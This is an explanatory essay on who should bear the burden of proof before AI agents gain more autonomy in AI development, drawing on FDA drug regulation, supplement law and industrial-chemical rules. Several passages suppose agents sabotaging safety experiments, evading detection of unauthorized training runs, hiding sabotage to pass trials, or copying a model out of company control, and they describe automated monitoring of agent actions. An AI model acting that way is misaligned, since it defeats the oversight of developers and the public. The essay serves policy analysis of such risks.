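# Burden of proof in authorizing AI autonomy in AI development

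## What it means to put the burden of proof on the developer

Companies that develop advanced AI systems are giving more of that work to AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and picks the next step. *AI autonomy in AI development* is how far agents choose, carry out and check this work without a person deciding each step. An *expansion* is any change that gives agents more autonomy, such as letting them add code that no engineer has read to the company's systems, or start training runs that no researcher has approved.

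A *default-off regime* forbids an expansion of AI autonomy until the developer has justified it and someone with authority has approved it. A *default-on regime* allows the expansion until someone shows that it is dangerous. The first puts the *burden of proof* on the developer, and the second puts it on anyone who wants to stop the expansion. Whoever bears the burden must supply the evidence, and loses if it is inconclusive. Governments have faced the same choice for medicines, industrial chemicals, genetic engineering and driverless cars, and have not always chosen the same regime.

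*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop with 20 participants, describes two worries behind a default-off rule. Agents with aims their developers did not intend could sabotage the work, for example by falsifying the result of a safety experiment. Automation could also speed up AI progress so much that governments and safety researchers fall behind. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, but Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear. In favour of going ahead, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that automated researchers could also work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI. It admits that the company does not yet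 know how to get safely to full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems with little or no human work.

### From writing code to choosing a successor's aims

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides model development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. AI agents can be used in any phase, and they could do more damage as they move from writing code towards making decisions.

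Most of the delegation began with writing code. A researcher describes a change, and the agent edits the files and runs the tests. The agent has little autonomy as long as a person reads the change before it enters the shared codebase. Its autonomy expands when the person stops reading the changes or another agent reads them instead.

Running experiments goes further, because the agent now produces the evidence people use to make decisions. One skill it needs is reproducing earlier work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce that paper's results. AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But when an agent designs and reports its own experiments, a researcher may see only the summary and would have to look for the variants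 that failed.

A training run sets a model's internal parameters from data, and a large one can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. An agent with permission to launch training runs can use a great deal of computing power and produce a new model whose abilities nobody has measured. Clymer and colleagues want developers to have tools that detect unauthorized training runs and work even when agents try to evade them.

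The furthest step is letting a model decide what to train its successor for, by choosing the data the successor learns from and the behaviour that training rewards. A mistake or deliberate distortion in these choices passes into the successor, and can pass on again if the successor makes the same choices for the next model.

### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on agent oversight and computing power use. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads",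 completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. These figures are uncertain because Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and no standard method exists for doing so. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Even if the August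 figure were six times too high, the share would still have risen substantially since February, so the increase is more certain than its size.

OpenAI's claim concerns a type of system, while Anthropic's concerns a share of work. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Over the previous six months, however, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a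 system. By the company's own account, then, people still chose a successor's aims.

Evidence from November 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes a qualification that matters more for the question of autonomy. People at Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came primarily from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that the autonomous contribution would soon grow.

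Anthropic's oversight figures show that each action an agent takes already goes ahead by default unless an automated monitor blocks it. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any moment on the company's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that the monitor checked every action before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a human. No company could run 30,000 agents by asking a person about each command, so the burden of proof becomes an issue when the company decides whether to let that many agents work under that monitor with those permissions.

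### The parts of a burden of proof

Suppose a developer wants to let its agents launch training runs below a certain size without human review. The claim that the developer bears the burden of proof combines answers to five separate questions.

| Question | Default-off answer | Default-on answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the evidence? | The developer | Whoever objects to the expansion |
| Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive? | The developer: a person goes on reviewing each run | The objector: agents launch runs unreviewed |
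| What must the evidence show, and how firmly? | That the risk is acceptable, to a set standard | That the risk is unacceptable, to a set standard |
| Who judges? | Someone who must approve beforehand | Someone who can intervene, often afterwards |
| What does silence by the deadline mean? | No | Yes |

Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive, because different parties can carry them. A rule might require the developer to hand over all its test results but still require the regulator to prove danger from them. Such a rule would allow autonomy by default, no matter how much evidence the developer had to submit.

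The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for the party with the burden to win. A plaintiff in an ordinary civil case need only show that a claim is more likely true than false, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A default-off rule with a very weak standard can allow nearly every expansion, so it can be less strict than a default-on rule that lets a regulator stop an expansion on reasonable suspicion.

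Agencies are often short of staff, so it matters what happens when they don't respond to a filing. Merger control in the United States splits the burden. Companies planning a large merger must file information and wait, usually for 30 days, and if the competition authorities do nothing in that time, the merger may go ahead. The companies supply the first evidence, but the government's inaction counts as permission. An AI rule with a 30-day limit and no reviewers qualified to read the filing would work the same way, whatever it was called.

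The outcome can depend on who judges, even when everyone uses the same definition. Anthropic's risk policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. The company wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times includes the twofold threshold, so the benchmark figure alone cannot settle the disagreement. There was a similar disagreement about earlier models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),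 the reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Weighing benefit against harm

A simple calculation shows when an expansion is worth allowing. Call its benefit B, the harm it might do H, and the probability of that harm p. Allowing the expansion is worth B − pH on average, and forbidding it is worth zero. So the expansion should go ahead if pH is smaller than B, which is the same as:

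p < B/H

Take B = 1 and H = 1,000, in whatever unit measures both. The limit is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If p is 0.01%, the expected harm is 0.1 and allowing the expansion gains 0.9 on average. If p is 1%, the expected harm is 10 and allowing it loses 9. (The formula assumes that the benefit arrives even when the harm does. If the harm wipes out the benefit, the limit becomes B/(B + H), here 1/1,001, which is nearly the same.)

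Now suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 0.01% and 1%. The limit of 0.1% lies inside that range, so the formula can't settle the question, and the outcome depends on the default. The agents wait under a default-off regime and start under a default-on regime.

A judge can make the mistake of allowing a harmful expansion or of blocking a safe one. In the example, allowing the expansion when p is really 1% loses 9 on average, and blocking it when p is really 0.01% loses 0.9. Switching from default-on to default-off makes the first mistake less common but the second more common, and only better evidence reduces both.

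The relative sizes of the two errors also determine how demanding the standard of proof should be. Suppose, to simplify further, that p is either 0.01% or 1%. Because wrongful permission is ten times as bad as wrongful blocking, a judge should allow the expansion only when at least ten times as confident in the low figure as in the high one, which means at least 10/11, or about 91%, confident in the low figure. A civil court's standard of "more likely than not" would be right if the two errors were equally bad, but it is far too lax here.

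A burden of proof settles what happens when reasonable people reach different decisions from the same evidence. A decision theorist may point out that one person can decide without it, by averaging the two figures weighted by their confidence in each. Someone who is 95% sure of the low figure gets a p of about 0.06% and allows the expansion. But a regulator who is only 80% sure of the low figure gets about 0.21% and forbids it.

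Disagreement about H has the same effect. If H is 100 instead of 1,000, the limit rises to 1% and the whole range falls within it, but if H is 10,000, the limit drops to 0.01% and the whole range exceeds it. Letting agents repair failing tests should therefore not require the same level of proof as letting them choose a successor's training data, even where the probability of something going wrong is similar.

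### Who holds the evidence, and who pays for delay

Showing that a probability is small takes a lot of evidence. To show by trials alone that p is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, since 0.999^3000 is roughly 0.05. That is easy to arrange for small coding tasks but infeasible for large training runs. An agent that hides its sabotage would also pass trials it should fail. The developer can instead make a safety case, a structured argument that draws on other kinds of evidence, but this also takes skilled people and time. Whichever side has to produce the evidence will therefore often lose by default.

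The developer also holds most of the evidence. METR's reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal staff surveys and much else, and held about 15 interviews. Few outsiders have had so much access, and they had it because Anthropic invited them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic then used its right to redact to remove a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

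His argument has force, and it shows why it is hard for outsiders to prove danger. Under a default-on regime, an objector needs documents that the developer may withhold for partly good reasons. Under a default-off regime, withholding them counts against the developer, which gives it a motive to open its files, at least to a judge who can keep them confidential. But a party that must prove safety will look hardest for evidence of safety, so the judge also needs access to the unfavourable material. Anthropic says it will embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would help under either default.

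Delay also affects the developer and the public differently. If an expansion of autonomy is off by default, the developer goes without its benefits and may fall behind competitors until the question is settled, so it wants a quick answer. If the expansion is on by default, the agents are already at work, and the developer has no reason to hurry while the public carries the risk. Evidence of danger may then come too late to be useful if the harm is irreversible, as when an agent copies a model out of the company's control. Wrongly blocking an expansion is usually temporary, because the block can be lifted once better evidence arrives.

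Waiting can set a developer back less than it seems. When OpenAI placed extra restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but OpenAI found that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. This is also a problem for default-off rules, because blocking one model may shift the work to another that the rule does not cover.

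Fast progress also makes evidence go out of date faster. At METR's estimated pace, six months of work at Anthropic brings about as much improvement as a year used to, so by the end of a six-month review, the company may have already replaced the model being reviewed. A default-off regime with slow reviewers could end up forbidding everything, safe or not. Under a default-on regime, slow objectors would always be trying to prove that outdated agents are dangerous.

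Finally, the developer and the public do not face the same benefit (B) and harm (H). Suppose the developer collects the whole benefit of 1 but would bear only 100 of the 1,000 in harm, because the rest would fall on other people. Its limit is then 1/100, or 1%, ten times the limit for society as a whole. A developer that judged its own request honestly, but counted only its own losses, would approve the expansion at any probability of harm below 1%, which includes every probability the evidence had left open.

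## Medicines and dietary supplements in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees both medicines and dietary supplements in the United States, under opposite burdens of proof. A company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Companies can sell most supplements without showing either, and the FDA must prove that a supplement is dangerous to remove it from the market. Medicines could also be sold without such proof until Congress changed the law in two steps, in 1938 after a mass poisoning and in 1962 after an epidemic of birth defects.

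### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, companies could sell a medicine without first giving the government any information. Congress later outlawed false claims of a cure, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman promoted for diabetes. The government showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

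In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an early drug against infections dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Nobody had tested the mixture, and the law did not require a test. The FDA assigned almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the product, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The missing six gallons killed 107 people, many of them children.

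A bill to replace the 1906 law had by then been stuck in Congress for years. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938 as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and companies now had to file evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA could refuse an application simply because the evidence did not show the drug was safe. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the application took effect automatically. The company therefore bore the burden of proof only if the FDA reviewed its application in time. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to *Part III* of the FDA's own history.

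### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. In an oral history for the agency, she recalled that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy start. About a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs, some of them half-time. On the 59th day someone would check that a letter had gone out about any drug that raised a concern, because staff feared approving one by oversight. Kelsey understood that this had happened once.

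Merrell's thalidomide application contained about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. Kelsey and her colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, declared the application incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that this restarted the 60-day review period. Merrell resubmitted, and they found the application incomplete again. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* reporting painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative knew of the letter but had not mentioned it to her. She then asked what the drug might do to a fetus exposed for months. Merrell had studied its use only late in pregnancy, and offered a warning label instead of a new study.

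On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. This surprised Kelsey, who had not been thinking of missing arms or legs. She described her objections as theoretical, based on the fact that "there was no evidence that it was safe". If the FDA had needed evidence of danger to pregnancy to withhold approval, it would have had none during the fourteen months the application had been pending. Merrell had hoped to be selling the drug by Christmas 1960. The FDA estimates that more than 10,000 children were affected in the 46 countries that had approved the drug.

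The 1938 Act controlled the sale of new drugs but left trials largely to the company. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, Merrell had distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 American patients while its application was pending. Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had a list of thirty or forty investigators. The full list, which the FDA obtained in April 1962, had more than 1,000 doctors, and the company had told some of them not to worry much about keeping records. The agency eventually identified 17 affected births in the United States. In about half, the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

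The Kefauver-Harris amendments, which Congress passed in October 1962, changed both the default and the standard of proof. The FDA now had to approve a drug's application before the drug could be sold, so a missed FDA deadline no longer counted as approval. Companies had to show effectiveness as well as safety. Under the amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963, they also had to send the FDA their safety evidence before the first human trial, and patients had to consent.

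The new standard, set in 1962, was "substantial evidence". The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) that Congress chose this phrase instead of "preponderance", the usual civil standard, so a company did not have to show that the weight of all the evidence favoured its drug. The company did have to produce adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Doctors' impressions did not count, however strongly held.

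### Reviewing the medicines already on sale

The amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938 after reviewing only their safety, about 4,000 of which were still sold. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to judge whether these drugs worked. The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013) describes how 180 specialists in thirty panels rated each claim for each drug separately, using the manufacturers' submissions, the FDA's files and the medical literature.

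The panels judged about 16,000 claims, and only 434 drugs, roughly 12%, turned out to be effective for everything their makers claimed. Sources differ on how many claims failed. The Supreme Court said 70% lacked substantial evidence, while according to the FDA's anniversary history, 40% of the uses were rated less than "effective". The panels used several intermediate ratings, such as "probably effective" and "effective but", which may account for some of the gap. By 1984, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, the FDA had found about 2,225 of some 3,400 products effective for at least one use, so about a third had been on sale for years without evidence that they worked for anything.

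Removing them was slow. In *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, the U.S. Supreme Court estimated that there could be 1,000 to 3,500 separate withdrawal hearings, each probably lasting weeks. It let the FDA refuse a hearing to any company that could not point to a single controlled study. Even so, the FDA (1996) was still publishing notices about Cyclospasmol, a circulation drug it had classed as "possibly effective" in 1971. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on one group of hormone tablets in May 2026 and five proceedings still open. Drugs in an open proceeding may stay on the market, so the old default has applied to them for more than sixty years.

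### Supplements and the ephedra ban

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 instead puts the burden of proof on the government. A supplement is unlawful if it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests. In a case about ephedra, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that the United States must prove every element in enforcement proceedings and that the judge decides afresh, without deferring to the agency. According to the statute's text on OpenJurist, the health secretary can ban a supplement at once as an imminent hazard, but must then promptly open formal proceedings to confirm the ban. A company using an ingredient that was not on sale before October 1994 must usually notify the FDA 75 days ahead and give its reasons for thinking the ingredient safe, but it does not need approval.

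| Law | What the seller must show first | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 Act, medicines | Nothing | The product is on sale |
| 1938 Act, medicines | Safety | Sales may begin after 60 days |
| 1962 amendments, medicines | Safety, and effectiveness in controlled studies | Sales may not begin |
| 1994 Act, supplements | Nothing for older ingredients, and a notice for new ones | The product is on sale |

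Defenders of the 1994 Act say that it rightly treats supplements as a kind of food. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C* cites a paper Hutt wrote for the industry, which points out that the government bears the same burden of proof for conventional foods. The comparison works for vitamin C but less well for ephedra, a plant whose active compounds raise blood pressure and heart rate, and which companies sold for weight loss and athletic performance.

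The FDA was warning doctors about ephedra by 1994. In June 1997, after receiving more than 800 reports of harm, it proposed limits on the dose. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded in 1999 that the evidence for the proposed limits was too weak, and the FDA withdrew them in 2000. Later that year, Haller and Benowitz analysed 140 of the reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and judged 62% of the events to be at least possibly related to ephedra. Ten of those events ended in death and 13 in permanent disability.

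Companies had no duty to pass on the complaints they received to the FDA. Metabolife, a leading ephedra seller, had assured the agency that no customer had told it of a serious illness. In 2002, under federal investigation, it handed over more than 13,000 complaints. In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. The same month, a RAND Corporation review found that ephedra and ephedrine roughly doubled or tripled the odds of heart palpitations and psychiatric symptoms in clinical trials, while adding about two pounds of weight loss a month over the short term. The FDA published its ban on 11 February 2004, according to the opinion in *Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Crawford*, and the ban took effect in April.

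The FDA won by arguing that a risk is "unreasonable" if it outweighs the benefit, so a product with little benefit can fail the test even if its risk is modest. Manufacturers sued, and in 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that weighing benefits in effect made the seller prove its product useful, which Congress had not required, and that the FDA had not shown low doses to be dangerous. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2006.

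Ephedra stayed on sale for about ten years while the FDA gathered evidence, whereas thalidomide was kept off the American market throughout its review. Ephedra was the harder case, since many people have heart attacks without taking it, while missing limbs are rare and conspicuous. That difficulty mattered so much because the FDA had to resolve it before it could act.

### What stricter approval costs

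A default-off regime also does damage, most of it invisible because nobody can name the patients whom an undeveloped medicine would have saved. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this damage in a 1973 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is critical of the agency, calls it the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. Peltzman found that about 41 new drug substances a year reached the American market in the decade or so before the amendments, and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. His model, which predicted introductions from the earlier size of the market, attributed the whole decline to the amendments. He estimated that the loss to patients, after subtracting the money they no longer wasted on useless drugs, was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

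The decline in new drug introductions is real, but its cause is open to dispute. It began before 1962, and thalidomide made doctors and companies everywhere more cautious, regardless of the law. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States in the 1960s with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, factors common to both countries explain a threefold fall, and American regulation might explain the further halving.

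Peltzman's estimate of waste is also open to question. He inferred it from sales, assuming that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they learn that it does little. The Drug Efficacy Study casts doubt on that assumption, since hundreds of drugs without proven effects had kept their buyers for years. Its results also suggest a smaller loss of effective drugs. If a third of the 41 drugs introduced each year before 1962 did not work, about 27 did, and the fall to 16 is about 40% instead of 60%. This calculation is rough, because the study counted products and Peltzman counted substances. Even so, the loss is large, and some of the missing drugs would have saved lives.

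Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), asked how strict the test for approving a drug should be. The usual threshold gives a drug that does nothing a 2.5% chance of passing. Lowering the threshold lets fewer useless drugs through but rejects more useful ones, unless trials are made larger and slower. The economists used data on the death and disability each disease causes in the United States to find the threshold with the lowest expected harm from both errors. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was about 28%, far looser than the usual one. For prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years, it was about 1.2%, which is stricter than the usual one.

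The effect of these thresholds depends on how many of the candidates work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs and half work. A 28% threshold then lets through about 140 useless drugs and nearly 500 useful ones. If only 100 work, it lets through about 250 useless drugs and at most 100 useful ones. A lax standard might itself reduce the share of drugs that work, by making it worthwhile to test weaker candidates.

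### What carries over to AI agents

Kelsey's review applies most directly to AI autonomy. She stopped a drug over a gap in the evidence, and she had not predicted the harm that followed abroad. Developers and regulators are also unlikely to foresee every failure that could occur once agents launch training runs without review. If objectors must prove danger, they can raise only the failures that someone has already thought of or seen.

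The trial loophole also applies to AI, where it is probably worse. Merrell put thalidomide into thousands of homes by calling it research. An AI company usually tries out a new level of autonomy on its own code and computers, so the trial is already the activity the rule is meant to control. A rule that covered only finished systems or sales would miss it. The closer model is the 1963 requirement to submit evidence before the first human trial, with exposure growing as results come in.

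The 1962 amendments gave manufacturers of drugs already on the market two years to find evidence that the drugs worked, and the FDA is still dealing with the unresolved cases. A law on AI autonomy would also come late, because agents at Anthropic and OpenAI already have wide permissions. It would have to specify whether those permissions lapse, continue until reviewed, or continue for good.

The evidence itself is much harder to transfer. A tablet sold ten years after a trial is chemically the same as the one tested, and the FDA inspects factories to keep it that way. AI developers, by contrast, soon replace a model, and in the meantime they change its tools, instructions and permissions, so a trial result for one combination may be a poor guide to the next.

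Medical trials also work because the patients are separate. One patient's bad reaction does not make the next patient more likely to have one, so a long run of patients without a serious reaction is strong evidence that such reactions are rare. But thousands of copies of one AI agent share the same flaws and may all fail in the same unusual situation. They also work on the same codebase and can message each other, so one failure can cause others. A company could still assign tasks at random to agents with more or less autonomy and compare the results. That would measure common errors fairly well but would provide little evidence about a rare failure that spreads through the whole company.

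Isakov and colleagues' 28% threshold for pancreatic cancer is defensible largely because the patients who take the risk are the ones who may be cured, and they have little to lose. If AI agents failed, the harm would fall largely on people outside the company, so a developer that wanted a similarly lenient standard would need to show that those people stood to gain as much as the patients do, or had agreed to the risk.

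## Industrial chemicals and the precautionary principle

Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide because the law let her refuse approval when there were gaps in the evidence. No such law covered most industrial chemicals. Companies make tens of thousands of solvents, dyes, flame retardants and plastics ingredients. Nobody tests them in clinical trials, and a cancer may appear thirty years after the exposure that caused it. The *precautionary principle* developed in environmental law in response to this problem. It is a family of principles holding that a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to delay protection, and its versions differ over who has to prove what.

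### Weak and strong versions

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still decline to act because the damage would be slight or the measure too expensive, and Principle 15 does not require the company behind the threat to prove anything.

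In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group, brought scientists, lawyers and campaigners together at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity rather than the public. It does not specify what the proponent must prove. *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), a policy of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, requires the proponent to prove "the harmlessness of the activity".

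The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is more procedural. Officials must identify a possible danger and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. If too much uncertainty remains, politicians decide whether to act. They should consider the views of a credible minority of scientists. Any measure should be proportionate and based on a comparison of the costs of acting and of not acting. It is provisional, but it ends when the science improves, not on a fixed date.

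The European Commission says that requiring approval before sale reverses the burden of proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives, because they are treated as dangerous until companies show otherwise. For other products, officials may place the burden on the producer case by case, but the Commission rejects this as a general rule. *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, adds that in most other cases consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger. According to EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, most experts agree that the principle does not in itself require bans or a reversed burden.

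| Version | What triggers it | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Not stated |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm | The proponent |
| European Commission, 2000 | A possible danger that scientists cannot yet evaluate with enough certainty | The producer where the law requires prior approval, otherwise decided case by case |
| Sierra Club, 2001 | A potential threat | The proponent, who must prove harmlessness |

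The *weak* version of the principle, as in the Rio Declaration, holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The *strong* version, as in the Sierra Club's policy, holds that nobody may go ahead without proof of safety. The weak version lowers the regulator's standard of proof without shifting the burden. It is compatible with a default-on regime, in which a regulator may still have to show some evidence of danger before intervening, but not conclusive evidence. Only the strong version creates a default-off regime.

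### The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act, the first US law to regulate industrial chemicals in general, met neither version of the precautionary principle. It let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical only if the agency had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical presented, or would present, an "unreasonable risk". The roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use when EPA began its reviews in 1979 stayed on sale without any review.

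Before EPA could order companies to test these chemicals, it had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that people or the environment were substantially exposed to it. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in 2006 that EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000. EPA also ran a voluntary programme covering about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year, but for more than 200 of them the industry had not agreed to supply data.

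A company had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production of a new chemical. If EPA did nothing, production could begin, much as sales of a new medicine could under the 1938 Act. Companies did not have to test the chemical first, and GAO found in 2005 that they generally did not. A company that ran tests voluntarily risked giving EPA grounds to restrict the chemical. EPA relied on models that predict a chemical's toxicity from that of chemicals with similar molecular structures. By 2005, it had acted to reduce exposure to about 3,500 of some 32,000 new chemicals.

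### The asbestos rule

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate. In 1979 EPA announced that it might regulate asbestos, and a panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1986 EPA concluded that exposure posed an unreasonable risk, and in 1989 it issued a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives saved were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

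Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but the Act told EPA to protect the public with "the least burdensome requirements". They interpreted the Act as ranking possible measures from warning labels, the least burdensome, to a total ban, the most burdensome. To impose a ban, EPA had to show that each milder measure would fail. It had compared only a world without asbestos and a world with no further regulation under the Act. EPA had not calculated what the measures in between would achieve because it believed that no exposure was free of risk, but the judges said Congress had not asked for zero risk.

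The judges also faulted how EPA had counted the rule's benefits. Asbestos diseases take decades to develop, yet EPA had counted only the lives its rule would save in the first thirteen years and listed the rest as "unquantified benefits". By that count, the ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million. The judges would not let uncounted lives outweigh costs of that size. Their criticism was fair, but EPA's method understated the rule's benefit, and EPA lost partly for that reason. The party that bears the burden of proof is held responsible for every weakness in its calculation, including those that favour the other side.

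Substitutes for asbestos could also kill. EPA accepted that plastic pipe might expose the workers who made it to a cancer risk similar to that of asbestos pipe, but it declined to evaluate the risk. Drivers who fitted asbestos-free brakes to cars designed for asbestos ones might crash more often. The judges ruled that EPA had to weigh such dangers once someone had produced credible evidence of them, since "a death is a death". They were less careful when they compared the few lives the pipe ban would save with up to 260 deaths from the carcinogen in plastic pipe. That figure appears to correspond to twenty deaths a year from all plants making the plastic, but the relevant number was the extra deaths caused by replacing asbestos pipe.

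The court did let EPA ban asbestos products that nobody was still making in the United States when the agency issued the rule, as well as uses that nobody had yet invented. A company with a good new use could apply for a waiver. For products already on sale, the court had rejected the waiver as a remedy because it would shift the burden onto the company. Existing uses were therefore allowed by default, while EPA could ban new ones until a company obtained a waiver, although the fibre is no safer in an old product than in a new one.

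Rothschild (2024) writes that EPA never again tried to use the Act to prohibit a chemical after this decision, and that people long regarded the law as a dead letter. GAO reported that by 2009 EPA had issued rules to control only five existing chemicals since 1976, while the European Union and a number of other countries had largely banned asbestos. The ruling may not explain all of this, since EPA had issued few rules before 1991 either.

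An AI law would cause the same problem if it let agents work until a regulator proved them dangerous and required the regulator to choose the least burdensome remedy. To require human approval of each training run, the regulator would have to show, using data held by the developer, that automated monitoring and limits on computing power would each be inadequate.

### The 2016 reform

Congress amended the Act in June 2016. For existing chemicals, it dropped the least-burdensome requirement and set deadlines for reviews, starting with ten chemicals. In March 2024 EPA used the new powers to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported, 35 years after its first attempt at a ban. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) says that two cases pending in the Fifth Circuit could again shape what EPA may do about existing chemicals.

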